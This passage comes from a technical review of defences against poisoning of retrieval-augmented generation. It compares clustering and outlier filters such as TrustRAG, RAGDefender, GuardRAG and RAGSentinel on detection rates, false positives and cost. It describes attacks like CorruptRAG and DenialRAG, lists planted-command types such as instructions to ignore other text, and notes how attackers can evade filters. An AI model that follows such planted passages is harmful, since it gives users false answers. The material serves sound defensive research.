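Applying TrustRAG and RAGDefender to the worked example requires a few more assumptions. Suppose that all the honest passages have a cosine of 0.60 with one another and 0.50 with each poisoned passage. Suppose also that the poisoned passages share enough wording to pass TrustRAG's check, that only the poisoned passages contain most of the key terms, and that answering the question requires one fact. The table shows what each published rule then deletes, using the reading of TrustRAG given above.

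| Poisoned passages, next to four honest ones | TrustRAG | RAGDefender | GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at cosine 0.95 | All three | All three | All three |
| Two at cosine 0.95 | Both | Both | Nothing |
| Three exact copies | All three | All three | Two, as duplicates |
| One | Nothing | One honest passage | Nothing |

The minimum group size explains the second row. TrustRAG and RAGDefender can act on a pair of passages. GuardRAG requires three that agree, so it is less likely to act on an honest pair but also misses poisoned pairs.

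RAGDefender's result in the last row follows from its formulas. Clustering separates the poisoned passage from the four honest ones, so n_min is 1 and RAGDefender correctly estimates that there is one poisoned passage. The filter then finds the most similar pair, two honest passages with a similarity of 0.60. They have equal scores, and the filter deletes one of them. The poisoned passage isn't in the pair, so it stays.

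The outcome is worse if at least three of the five passages contain most of the key terms, which is plausible when the honest passages are all about the same subject. The filter then estimates that 5 − 1 = 4 passages are poisoned. Four passages can form six pairs, and the six most similar pairs all come from the four honest passages, so the filter deletes those four and gives the language model only the poisoned one. Kim and colleagues designed the filter for heavier attacks and tested it mainly on sets with at least as many poisoned passages as honest ones.

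With three poisoned passages, the same mistake about key terms does less damage. The estimate rises from 3 to 4, so the filter uses six pairs, of which three are poisoned and three honest. Each poisoned passage appears in two pairs and scores 2 × 0.95² = 1.81. An honest passage can score at most 3 × 0.60² = 1.08. The filter deletes the three poisoned passages first, then one honest passage.

The multi-step rule would miss these three poisoned passages. Each has a mean similarity of 0.65 to the others, above the overall average of 0.59, but its median similarity of 0.50 is below the median of 0.55 for all seven passages. The clean passages also have medians of 0.55. No passage passes both tests, so the estimated number of poisoned passages is zero and the filter deletes nothing.

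All three filters need little computation because they compare only a few vectors. Kim and colleagues measured an average of 0.77 seconds per question for RAGDefender without a graphics processor. Zhou and colleagues found that adding the K-means stage made question answering take 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Neither filtering step uses the language model to judge passages.

### Variants: whole collections and single sentences

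The filters above look at one retrieved set at a time, but Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, apply K-means to the whole document collection before retrieval. Their filter flags a document if its cosine similarity to the centre of its cluster is above a threshold. They tested thresholds from 0.86 to 0.90. A language model then extracts the document's entities, the relations between them and its main claim, and compares these with those of ten documents the researchers had checked by hand. The filter deletes a document only if it is flagged and also scores too low on this comparison. One of the paper's equations reverses the cluster condition, but the pseudocode gives the rule as described here.

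Requiring both signs should keep many honest documents that are close to a cluster centre. It also makes the filter depend on the language model's judgment, and on whether ten checked documents are a useful standard for a collection covering thousands of subjects. The running time is also hard to assess. As written, the procedure requires a language model to process every document, which would mean 2.7 million for Natural Questions. Si and colleagues report little more than a minute per batch, so they must have processed far fewer documents or left this preparation out of the timing. After retrieval, a second stage prompts the language model to discard passages that conflict with the question, with one another or with its own knowledge.

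*EcoSafeRAG* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works with single sentences instead. Its filter fetches 100 passages, splits them into sentences, and selects the sentences most similar to the question. For each selected sentence, it embeds the rest of the passage, called the context. Two sentences that give different episode counts for a television series may look equally plausible, but passages that an attacker writes from one template will tend to have similar contexts.

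The filter groups the contexts with DBSCAN, which finds crowded regions. A point with enough neighbours within a fixed radius starts a group, and the group spreads through any neighbours that also have enough points around them. Points that no group reaches count as noise. Yao and colleagues use a radius of 0.6 and a minimum of four points. The filter then judges how varied the contexts are by a rule that counts both groups and noise points. If they vary too little, it rejects all the selected sentences along with their passages.

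Clustering would normally treat a single poisoned passage as noise, so Yao and colleagues first add bait texts that imitate known manipulation attempts: emotional blackmail, forced choices, appeals to role-play, and commands to ignore other text. They include each type four times so that it forms its own group. A planted passage that resembles one of these types can then join that group, and the filter deletes any passage whose context joins a bait group. The method therefore depends on knowing in advance what an attack looks like, and it suits planted commands much better than calm, false statements, such as one that puts a town in the wrong county.

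The filter catches most passages like those in the original attack with a simpler test than clustering. It deletes any passage containing a sentence with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 to the question. A passage that opens with a copy of the question fails this test whether or not it belongs to a group. Yao and colleagues found the test so effective against this attack that they switched it off to measure what clustering contributed. An attacker can avoid the test by leaving out the copied question, and Zou and colleagues' attack was no less effective on HotpotQA without it.

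## How much poison do clustering filters remove in tests?

Clustering filters remove most poisoned passages, often more than nine in ten, when an ordinary attack uses two or more of them. The filters' developers report this, and other teams found much the same when they tested TrustRAG. Reports differ much more on how many clean passages the filters also remove.

### Detection rates

Jiao and colleagues give the fullest figures. In their main test of GuardRAG, five of the ten passages in each retrieved set are poisoned, and one of six language models answers from the passages the filter leaves. They used the three attacks whose distances they had measured. The ASR column is an average over the six models.

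| Attack | Test set | Poisoned passages removed | Honest passages removed | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Natural Questions | 100% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Original | HotpotQA | 100% | 3% | 4.0% |
| Original | MS MARCO | 95% | 10% | 8.0% |
| White-box | Natural Questions | 98% | 2% | 5.7% |
| White-box | HotpotQA | 99% | 1% | 6.0% |
| White-box | MS MARCO | 87% | 8% | 16.2% |
| PoisonCraft | Natural Questions | 98% | 0% | 4.5% |
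| PoisonCraft | HotpotQA | 99% | 0% | 2.2% |
| PoisonCraft | MS MARCO | 99% | 1% | 2.7% |

GuardRAG's weakest result, 87%, was for white-box passages on MS MARCO. Judging by the distances, these passages were the most likely to split across clusters, and GuardRAG deletes only one cluster per question.

Kim and colleagues report RAGDefender's detection rate for one setting, Natural Questions at 4x, with 20 poisoned passages and five honest ones. The filter removed 94% of the poisoned passages, or 18.8 of the 20. It always deletes as many passages as it estimates are poisoned, which was 21.4 here, so it must also have deleted about 2.6 of the five honest passages. That leaves the language model with roughly 1.2 poisoned passages and 2.4 honest ones.

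That is a high false-positive rate, but the system can still answer correctly. Each of these sets has one passage known to contain the answer and four that are only loosely related, so the filter can remove half of the clean passages and still keep the useful one. With GPT-4o, accuracy in this setting was 73% to 75% and ASR was 3% for all three attacks that Kim and colleagues tried.

Zhou and colleagues report F1 for TrustRAG's first stage, which uses K-means. The table shows their results for the original attack. The F1 and retention figures use the BGE encoder, and the ASR figures use Llama 3.1 8B.

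| Test set | Planted, for five places | F1 | Honest passages kept | ASR, no defence | ASR, stage 1 | ASR, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2 | 89.5 | 91% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | 3 | 96.9 | 93% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | 4 | 90.8 | 92% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 98.1 | – | 98% | 6% | 2% |
| HotpotQA | 2 | 90.2 | 82% | 94% | 2% | 5% |
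| HotpotQA | 3 | 95.6 | 84% | 94% | 3% | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 4 | 91.9 | 90% | 97% | 12% | 4% |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 99.6 | – | 99% | 6% | 4% |
| MS MARCO | 2 | 73.4 | 69% | 93% | 6% | 7% |
| MS MARCO | 3 | 84.1 | 73% | 94% | 7% | 7% |
| MS MARCO | 4 | 87.2 | 88% | 96% | 18% | 8% |
| MS MARCO | 5 | 94.2 | – | 97% | 7% | 5% |

With a single planted passage, F1 falls below 10, a case that the next section takes up.

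The rows with five planted passages show that TrustRAG's software deletes more passages than the published description suggests. On HotpotQA, five planted passages fill nearly every place in the retrieved set. K-means splits them into two groups, and deleting only one group would remove at most four of the five, for an F1 of at most 89. The reported F1 is 99.6, so the software must usually delete both groups.

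The language model then has almost nothing to read and answers from its training. On Natural Questions with five planted passages, GPT-4o was right 79% of the time after first-stage filtering, compared with 76% with no retrieved passages. Llama was right 67% and 70% of the time, respectively. The low ASR in these rows shows that the filter removed the poison, but there were hardly any clean passages for it to keep.

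### Why four planted passages did more damage than three

With TrustRAG's first stage, ASR jumps when four passages are planted and drops again at five. One would expect it to rise steadily with the number of planted passages, or to fall steadily if bigger groups are easier to spot. On Natural Questions with Llama, it goes from 3% to 19% to 6%. GPT-4o and Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter open model, show the same jump, to 15% and 18%. The jump also appears on the other two test sets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

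We can estimate the detection rate from the F1 and retention figures if we assume that the retriever returned every planted passage and that F1 pools the passages from all questions. By this estimate, the filter removed about 98% of the poison on Natural Questions with three planted passages and 85% with four. Adding the fourth passage lowers the estimate from 86% to 80% on MS MARCO and from nearly 100% to 87% on HotpotQA.

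With three planted passages on Natural Questions, about 0.05 poisoned passages and 1.9 clean ones per question get through the filter. With four, about 0.6 poisoned passages and 0.9 clean ones get through, so the model receives more poison and less evidence against it.

The fall in detection may come from forcing the passages into two groups. If there are two honest passages, K-means can put them in one group and the three poisoned passages in the other. A lone honest passage must either form its own group or share one with poisoned passages. The wording in a shared group differs, so the wording check tends to keep the whole group, including the poisoned passages. With five planted passages, there is rarely an honest passage in either group, which would explain why ASR drops again.

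Jiao and colleagues' average distances suggest that K-means can get stuck in such a grouping. On MS MARCO, poisoned passages are about 0.38 apart and 0.60 from honest ones. If one poisoned passage starts out paired with the honest passage and the other three form the second group, the stray passage is 0.60/2 = 0.30 from the centre of its pair and √(2/3) × 0.38 = 0.31 from the centre of the other group, so K-means leaves it where it is. On Natural Questions, it is 0.36 from the centre of its pair and 0.31 from the centre of the other group, so K-means would move it to join the other poisoned passages. The explanation therefore works for a typical MS MARCO question, but it works for a Natural Questions question only if the poisoned passages are unusually spread out or unusually close to the honest one.

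In TrustRAG's second stage, the language model compares the passages with its own knowledge. On Natural Questions with four planted passages, this lowers ASR from 19% to 1% and raises accuracy from 51% to 85%. Where the first stage already works well, the second hardly lowers ASR, and on HotpotQA it slightly raises ASR. There it mainly improves accuracy, for example from 56% to 84% on Natural Questions with three planted passages.

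### The choice of algorithm and threshold

RAGDefender uses clustering only to estimate how many passages are poisoned, but the choice of algorithm still greatly affects its results. On Natural Questions at 4x, Kim and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR), averaged over six language models, of 6% with agglomerative clustering, 16% with K-means and 44% with DBSCAN. DBSCAN probably does badly because RAGDefender's formula is designed for exactly two groups.

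Jiao and colleagues also got the best results from agglomerative clustering, but DBSCAN failed in a different way. Inside GuardRAG, it removed 48% of the clean passages on MS MARCO, compared with 10% for agglomerative clustering. They also found that Affinity Propagation, which picks representative passages and assigns the rest to them, removed many clean passages. Mean Shift, which moves each point towards the nearest dense region, missed more poisoned passages. Both teams had built their filters around agglomerative clustering, so they may have tuned the alternatives less.

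The distance threshold matters at least as much for GuardRAG. Jiao and colleagues compared their per-question threshold with three fixed ones, using five poisoned passages. Each cell gives the share of poisoned passages removed, then the share of honest passages removed.

| Threshold | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.4 | 48% / 0% | 54% / 0% | 18% / 7% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 64% / 0% | 67% / 2% | 63% / 11% |
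| Fixed at 0.6 | 85% / 8% | 89% / 12% | 83% / 24% |
| Set per question | 100% / 6% | 100% / 3% | 95% / 10% |

A threshold of 0.4 missed about half or more of the poisoned passages, even though they are only 0.35 to 0.38 apart on average. The distances vary a lot between questions. One of the poisoned Macungie passages, for example, is 0.41 from its nearest neighbour and would not merge with anything at 0.4.

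Fetching ten passages instead of five affects accuracy more than ASR. Jiao and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B and three poisoned passages:

| Passages fetched | Filter | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 76% | 22% |
| 10 | None | 74% | 26% |
| 5 | Clustering and deletion | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | Full GuardRAG | 3% | 86% |

Retrieving more passages has almost no effect without the filter. After the filter removes the poison, however, a set of ten has about seven clean passages left, compared with only about two in a set of five.

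RAGDefender's two stages also work much better together. On Natural Questions at 6x poisoning (30 poisoned passages among 35), the average attack success rate was 34% with only the first stage, 52% with only the second and 5% with both. In the second-stage-only test, Kim and colleagues fixed the number of deletions at half of the retrieved set, so at least 12 poisoned passages would survive even a perfect ranking. The 52% is therefore a poor measure of the second stage's ranking, and mainly shows that this stage needs a good estimate of how many passages to delete.

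Average ASR stayed between 5% and 8% for all tested values of the filter's two other settings, the exponent and the number of key terms. Kim and colleagues chose the best values on Natural Questions itself, so the 5% figure may make the filter look slightly better than it is.

### The same filter in other systems

A filter that works in a simple system may do much less in another one. Kim and colleagues put RAGDefender into three more elaborate designs, using Llama-2-7B and the original attack at 6x:

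- In Self-RAG, where the model is trained to judge the passages it reads, average ASR over the three test sets fell from 64% to 13%.
- In REPLUG, where the model reads passages separately and the system combines its predictions, it fell from 74% to 19%.
- In BlendedRAG, which mixes keyword search with embedding search, it fell only from 90% to 62%.

With RAGDefender, BlendedRAG's ASR was still 78% on MS MARCO. On Natural Questions it was 62%, compared with 5% for the same language model in the simple system at the same level of poisoning. Self-RAG and REPLUG may cope better with leftover poison because they do not simply give the model all the passages at once, but that would not explain why BlendedRAG does so much worse than the simple system. These results count against assuming that RAGDefender works equally well in any system.

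Changing the retriever made almost no difference. On MS MARCO, average ASR was 7% with each of three retrievers at 1x, 2x and 4x, and 11% or 12% at 6x. However, the tests assume that every retriever returns all the poisoned passages, which weakens the evidence that the choice of retriever matters little.

Very heavy poisoning defeats the filter. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate rose from 8% at 1x to 82% at 100x. The multi-step rule deletes at most half of the passages, so at 100x it leaves around a hundred poisoned passages and at most two clean ones. Few attackers would plant 200 passages for one question, and doing so would be easy to notice.

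### Tests of TrustRAG by other teams

Zhang and colleagues tested TrustRAG, with both stages, against 13 attacks on Natural Questions, using GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate was between 0% and 6% for every attack. For the original attack it fell from 62% to 5%, so TrustRAG was still effective with a new set of questions and a different language model.

Accuracy held up less well. Under the original attack, it was 68% with TrustRAG, compared with 82% for an undefended system that was not attacked. Across the researchers' test sets, most accuracy losses were above 20%. They found in TrustRAG's logs that the first stage often deleted every retrieved passage, even when none was poisoned. The F1 figures on HotpotQA also imply that the software deletes both groups.

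Phantom, one of the 13 attacks, tries to make a system refuse any question that contains a trigger word. In this test the retriever never returned Phantom's passages, so the results show how the TrustRAG defence affects accuracy on clean passages. The undefended system answered 99% of the questions correctly, and TrustRAG lowered this to 82%.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, measured the false alarms directly. They compared TrustRAG with their own filter, RAGuard, which is unrelated to the 2026 paper of that name. The table shows their results for the original attack alongside the false alarms that Zhou and colleagues found on unpoisoned sets, again with the BGE encoder.

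| Test set | Poison removed | Honest passages removed under attack | Honest passages removed, no attack | Same, by Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 94% | 55% | 21% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 98% | 69% | 33% | 19% |
| MS MARCO | 92% | 67% | 47% | 33% |

Without an attack, the two teams' results differ by 8 to 14 points, but the test sets rank in the same order. Under attack, the gap is much wider, since Zhou and colleagues found that the first stage removed between 7% and 31% of honest passages. The test settings may explain much of this gap. Cheng and colleagues plant five poisoned passages per question, the only level of poisoning for which Zhou and colleagues give no retention figure. Any honest passage left in such a set is likely to be removed when TrustRAG deletes both groups. Cheng and colleagues also describe TrustRAG as including the language model's own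 assessment, so their count may include passages that the second stage removed.

Zhou and colleagues could easily have missed the harm from deleting unpoisoned passages, because their language models hardly needed the passages to answer Natural Questions. Without an attack, Llama was right 70% of the time with no retrieval and 71% with it, and GPT-4o scored 76% both ways. A model searching a company's own files would need the passages much more, since it could not have learned the answers in training.

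The two outside studies also have limits. Cheng and colleagues had a competing filter to promote, and the studies are not fully independent of each other because they share two authors. Neither study tested RAGDefender or GuardRAG. Jiao and colleagues did not compare GuardRAG with the other two clustering filters, and Kim and colleagues compared RAGDefender only with other kinds of defence.

### Running costs

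Most of the time these defences add comes from extra calls to a language model. TrustRAG with both stages makes three calls per question and takes 2.1 to 2.3 times as long as an undefended system. RobustRAG, which has the language model answer from each passage separately, averaged 9.6 seconds per question in Kim and colleagues' tests, about 12 times as long as RAGDefender.

Jiao and colleagues measured 7.7 seconds per question for GuardRAG and 12.0 for RobustRAG. InstructRAG, which asks the model to explain how the passages support its answer, took 1.6 seconds. But GuardRAG used about 410 tokens of language-model text per question, while the other defences used 1,470 to 1,980, partly because GuardRAG passes on fewer passages. The teams used different hardware, so their times are not comparable.

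### What the tests have in common

Most of these results come from about 100 questions per test set. Even if no attack succeeds in 100 questions, the true success rate could be around 3%. Jiao and colleagues averaged three runs, Zhang and colleagues five, and Kim and colleagues ten. Averaging repeated runs evens out the randomness in a model's replies but does not add variety to the questions.

The tests also use overlapping attacks. Jiao and colleagues use the passages that Zou and colleagues released, and Cheng and colleagues use the same 100 questions and false answers per test set. Zhang and colleagues instead chose new questions and generated new passages with GPT-4o-mini, and TrustRAG still kept ASR low. But their passages for each question also came from a single model and a fixed method.

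Many of the language models used in these tests are old. Kim and colleagues used Llama 2, Vicuna, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and Cheng and colleagues mainly used GPT-3.5. The most recent are GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which Jiao and colleagues used. The models' age matters for ASR but not for the detection rate of a filter that doesn't use the language model. In the original attack on MS MARCO, GuardRAG removed 95% of the poison whichever model generated the answers, while ASR ranged from 2% with GPT-4o to 20% with Llama-2-7B.

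## Can a single poisoned passage be found as an outlier?

A clustering filter has no group of poisoned passages to find when an attacker plants only one. With one poisoned passage among five, Zhou and colleagues measured F1 scores of 2 to 10 for TrustRAG's first stage, depending on the encoder and test set. The highest, 9.7 on HotpotQA, means the filter removed about 9% of the poisoned passages, assuming the retriever returned all of them.

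Most of these misses are by design, because TrustRAG's wording check keeps a lone poisoned passage for the second stage to handle. But clustering alone does no better than chance. With the wording check switched off, F1 rose only to between 17 and 36, and the filter removed about half of the honest passages. Deleting each passage at random with probability one half would give an F1 of about 29. On HotpotQA, all three encoders scored below that level, so the planted passage was more often outside the tighter group than in it. This is weak evidence for trying the opposite rule, which would suspect the passage that stands apart.

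With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the first stage lowered the single passage's success rate from 73% to 50%, and both stages together lowered it to 9%. With GPT-4o, the rate fell from 39% to 35% after the first stage and to 4% after both. The first stage removed only about 2% of the poison on this test set, so the fall from 73% to 50% with Llama may come from some other difference between the two set-ups. Nearly all of the reliable protection therefore comes from the language model's own knowledge.

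Kim and colleagues report an attack success rate of 20% for RAGDefender with one planted passage, on HotpotQA with the small open model Vicuna-7B. They give no figure without the defense, so the filter's contribution is unclear and may have been small. Their HotpotQA sets normally have two clean passages, so one poisoned passage makes three. In a set of three, the published rule counts at most one passage as poisoned and then deletes one member of the most similar pair. Both members have the same score, so even if the poisoned passage is in that pair, its removal depends on how the software breaks the tie.

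### One document is often enough

Two recent attacks use only one poisoned document per question. One is CorruptRAG, introduced in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions with four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. In the same tests, one passage from the original attack by Zou and colleagues succeeded for 52% to 83%.

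In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested another single-document attack on eight language models and measured success rates of 31% to 94%. They also retested one version of CorruptRAG, which succeeded for 36% to 91% of questions. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, its success rate was 44% in their test and 85% in the original one. Part of the gap may come from the choice of questions, because they kept only those that the system answered correctly without an attack. Newer models were not consistently safer. CorruptRAG succeeded more often against GPT-5.5 than against GPT-4o on all three test sets.

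TrustRAG, with both stages, left DenialRAG's success rate at 24% to 73% across six models. Teams report different results for TrustRAG even against the original attack. For one planted passage on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, Zhurekbay and colleagues found that it lowered the attack success rate only from 56% to 47%, while Zhou and colleagues reported 9%. A third team, whose own filter is described below, also measured 9%, but with ten retrieved passages instead of five. The 47% may therefore reflect a different implementation.

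### Why distance from the question does not help

An outlier filter measures each passage's distance from a reference point. The question is a poor reference point, even though the attacker cannot change it, because the retriever has already selected every passage, poisoned or legitimate, for being close to the question. Removing the furthest passages would mostly discard loosely related legitimate text, and removing the nearest would discard some of the best evidence along with the poison.

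A plot in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* shows poisoned passages right beside their target questions, and the paper warns that a rule using only embeddings could miss poison and also discard relevant text. The plot reduces the embeddings to two dimensions, so it cannot rule out a gap in the dimensions it leaves out. GMTP instead finds the words that contribute most to a passage's similarity score and checks how predictable they are to a language model, which makes it suited to detecting attacks that insert unnatural strings.

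Distance from the other passages is only slightly more informative. In Jiao and colleagues' measurements of the original attack on Natural Questions, poisoned passages were on average only 0.04 further from clean passages than clean passages were from each other, and on MS MARCO they were closer. A threshold based on such small differences would misclassify many poisoned and clean passages.

### How RAGSentinel scores passages

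Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, use a different vector for each passage. Their filter measures how adding the passage to the question changes the internal state of an encoder. The encoder is separate from the language model that answers, and by default it is an open model called BGE-M3. For ten retrieved passages, the filter works as follows:

1. Give the encoder a prompt with only the question, and record the vector at the last token of its final layer. Call this h₀.
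2. Do the same with each passage added to the prompt, which gives h₁ to h₁₀. The shift for passage i is δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀.
3. Keep only the coordinates in which at least one passage causes a fairly large shift.
4. Shorten any unusually long shift to a limit B, without changing its direction.
5. Subtract the average of the ten shifts from each one. The result for passage i is its residual, zᵢ.
6. Find the geometric median of the residuals, c.
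7. Give each passage a score for how far its residual points away from c and from its nearest neighbours.
8. Keep the passages with the lowest scores, up to half of the set.

The limit B is the median of the shift lengths plus their median absolute deviation (the median distance of the lengths from their median). Step 3 uses the same formula to set its cut-off for coordinates.

Step 5 removes what the ten shifts have in common, which Quan and colleagues take to be the topic. They argue that what remains reflects the passage's position on the answer, and that an attacker cannot remove the trace of a false claim by rewording it. They do not report a test in which only the answer changes, so their explanation of why the filter works is still a hypothesis.

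The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the residuals. On a line, it is the ordinary median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the average is 22 and the median is 3, and raising the 100 to 1,000 changes only the average. Similarly, a minority of poisoned passages can move the geometric median only a limited distance away from the clean ones.

The score in step 7 is a weighted average of two cosine distances:

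dᵢ = (1 − λ) × (1 − cos(zᵢ, c)) + λ × (average of 1 − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) over the four nearest neighbours j)

The filter recalculates the weight λ for each question, favouring whichever distance varies more between passages. The neighbour term is meant to catch a poisoned passage whose embedding points in roughly the right direction but has no clean passages near it.

For step 8, the filter takes the fifth-lowest score, R, and widens it to a radius that adapts to the question:

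radius = R × (1 + 1/(1 + σ))

Here σ is the median absolute deviation of the scores divided by their median, so the radius lies between R and 2R. The filter forwards the five passages with the lowest scores inside the radius.

As RAGSentinel is written, the radius never affects which passages the language model receives. At least five passages always have scores of R or less, and the radius is never smaller than R. RAGSentinel therefore always keeps the five lowest-scoring passages in each set of ten and deletes the other five, whether or not there has been an attack.

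This makes its published false-positive rates misleading. Quan and colleagues report rates of 1% to 6%, but they count only passages outside the radius as removed. With one poisoned passage in ten, even a perfect run deletes four of the nine honest passages, which is a false-positive rate of 44% by the definition used for the other filters.

### A worked example

Suppose each shift has only two coordinates. Eight honest passages each cause the shift (10, 0), a ninth honest passage causes (9.6, 2.8), and the poisoned passage causes (0, 10). All ten shifts have length 10, so step 4 does not change them. The ninth passage's shift is about 16 degrees from those of the other honest passages.

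The average shift is (8.96, 1.28). Subtracting it gives these residuals:

| Passage | Residual | Cosine distance from c |
|---|---|---|
| Eight honest passages | (1.04, −1.28) | 0 |
| Ninth honest passage | (0.64, 1.52) | 1.47 |
| Poisoned passage | (−8.96, 8.72) | 1.99 |

Most of the residuals are at (1.04, −1.28), so that point is the geometric median. The poisoned passage is almost directly opposite, close to the maximum distance of 2, and the filter removes it.

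But the ninth passage also gets a high score, although its original shift was similar to the others'. Subtracting the average removed most of what the honest passages had in common and left short residuals, so a modest difference between two honest passages can produce a large angle between their residuals. An honest passage with unusual content can score nearly as high as a false one.

### Results with one poisoned passage in ten

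Quan and colleagues tested RAGSentinel on 100 questions from each test set. The table shows their results for the original attack and the accuracy without an attack.

| Language model | Test set | ASR, no defence | ASR, TrustRAG | ASR, RAGSentinel | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 40% | 18% | 4% | 71% | 69% |
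| Mistral 7B | HotpotQA | 60% | 17% | 9% | 73% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | MS MARCO | 34% | 14% | 5% | 82% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 38% | 9% | 3% | 78% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 51% | 19% | 6% | 76% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MS MARCO | 32% | 8% | 5% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 39% | 18% | 6% | 69% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 61% | 24% | 11% | 71% | 69% |
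| Qwen 2.5 7B | MS MARCO | 34% | 20% | 9% | 77% | 74% |

With two further attacks included, the attack success rate against RAGSentinel was between 3% and 11% in every test. Deleting five of ten passages at random would leave the poisoned passage in place half of the time. With Mistral, deleting passages by RAGSentinel's scores left it in place for only 5% to 10% of questions, so the scores help identify a lone poisoned passage.

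Some of RAGSentinel's protection may come from its prompt, which tells the language model that the evidence may contain noise and that it should not copy isolated or misleading claims. Quan and colleagues do not report a test of this prompt without the filter. The low miss rates suggest that the filter provides most of the protection, but they don't show how much the prompt adds.

The filter lowers accuracy by an average of six points when there is no attack. Llama lost 15 points on HotpotQA and 14 on MS MARCO. Deleting half of the evidence is a likely cause, especially on HotpotQA, where an answer can depend on two separate passages. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen lost only two points on HotpotQA with the same filter.

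TrustRAG sometimes balances accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) better than RAGSentinel. Under the original attack on MS MARCO with Llama, TrustRAG had an accuracy of 89% and an ASR of 8%, compared with 71% and 5% for RAGSentinel. RAGSentinel would be the better choice only for an operator who valued a three-point reduction in ASR more than 18 points of accuracy, and with 100 questions the three-point difference is within sampling error.

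Changing the encoder made little difference. The attack success rate stayed between 1% and 9% across four encoders, with Mistral as the answering model. RAGSentinel took about one second per question, roughly twice as long as the undefended system.

### What the filter keeps

Quan and colleagues report the scores for three questions, each with two poisoned passages. One question is which station broadcast an episode of a series by Max Mutchnick and David Kohan. The poisoned passages name FOX and have the two highest scores, so the filter removes them and the model correctly answers NBC. But the passage with the lowest score, which the filter puts first in the prompt, is about an educational film on teenage love. A low score means that a passage's residual is consistent with those of the other passages, whether or not the passage is useful.

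In another case, about the age for withdrawing money from a retirement account, two honest pages with FAQ lists score higher than one of the poisoned passages. The filter still succeeds because it deletes both poisoned passages, along with those two pages and a third honest one.

Some printed scores are as high as 3.96. The formula cannot produce a score above 2, because it averages two cosine distances that are each at most 2. The software must therefore calculate scores differently from how the paper describes.

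An experiment on the geometric median has a similar problem. When Quan and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary average, ASR rose from 4–9% to 8–13%, which they take as evidence that the geometric median is important. But after step 5 the average of the residuals is exactly zero, and the cosine with a zero vector is undefined. Either the software didn't follow the description, or rounding errors determined the reference direction. If rounding errors did, the modest rise in ASR would suggest that the neighbour term accounts for most of the defence's effect.

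### The honest-majority assumption

Like other outlier filters, RAGSentinel needs most of the retrieved passages to be clean. An attacker can't break this assumption with one document but can with five, and the filter cannot detect how many have been planted.

Performance falls well before the poisoned passages reach half. Quan and colleagues varied their number in a set of ten and averaged the results over the three test sets:

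| Poisoned passages in ten | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 68% |
| 2 | 12% | 61% |
| 3 | 22% | 53% |
| 4 | 36% | 44% |

All four rows satisfy the honest-majority assumption, so an honest majority is not enough for the filter to work well. The neighbour term helps explain the decline. A single poisoned passage has four honest nearest neighbours, but when there are four poisoned passages, three of each one's neighbours can be poisoned, and similar poisoned passages then lower one another's scores. Two passages from different attacks were no harder to handle than one, with an ASR of 3% to 12%.

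Retrieving more passages may help, since it dilutes a fixed number of poisoned ones. With Mistral and one poisoned passage, raising the number retrieved from 8 to 18 lowered the attack success rate from 8% to 2% on HotpotQA but brought no steady improvement on MS MARCO.

Outlier filters also assume that most retrieved passages are honest, but that honest majority may be mostly irrelevant text. In the CorruptRAG paper, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the top five passages for each of 50 unattacked Natural Questions queries. For most queries, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. A passage with the right answer can therefore be in as small a minority as a poisoned one. In that case, an outlier filter works only if the correct passage and the irrelevant ones have similar vectors for some reason other than a shared answer.

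### What the theorem guarantees

Quan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every passage RAGSentinel keeps is honest. One condition is an honest majority. Another is that the honest residuals point in similar directions, and that every poisoned residual points in a clearly different one. The honest residuals must also have an average that is far enough from zero. If r₀ is a lower bound on the length of that average, the theorem requires:

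r₀ > Δ × k/(k − 2k′)

Here k is the number of retrieved passages, k′ is the number of poisoned ones, and Δ is the largest distance between any two honest residuals. With one poisoned passage in ten, r₀ must be more than 1.25Δ.

Step 5 makes this very hard to satisfy. Subtracting the average makes the ten residuals sum to zero, so the nine honest ones must add up to the negative of the poisoned residual, z_p:

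average honest residual = −z_p / 9

The honest average is therefore one ninth as long as the poisoned residual. The honest average exceeds 1.25Δ only if the poisoned residual is longer than 9 × 1.25Δ = 11.25Δ. A lone poisoned passage must then be more than 11 times as far from zero as the two most different honest passages are from each other.

Under Step 4, no shift is longer than B, so the poisoned shift can differ from the average honest shift by at most 2B. The poisoned residual is nine tenths of that difference, or at most 1.8B. The spread Δ must then be less than 1.8B/11.25 = 0.16B. Even if the poisoned shift pointed in exactly the opposite direction from the honest ones, all nine honest shifts would have to lie within about 9 degrees of one another.

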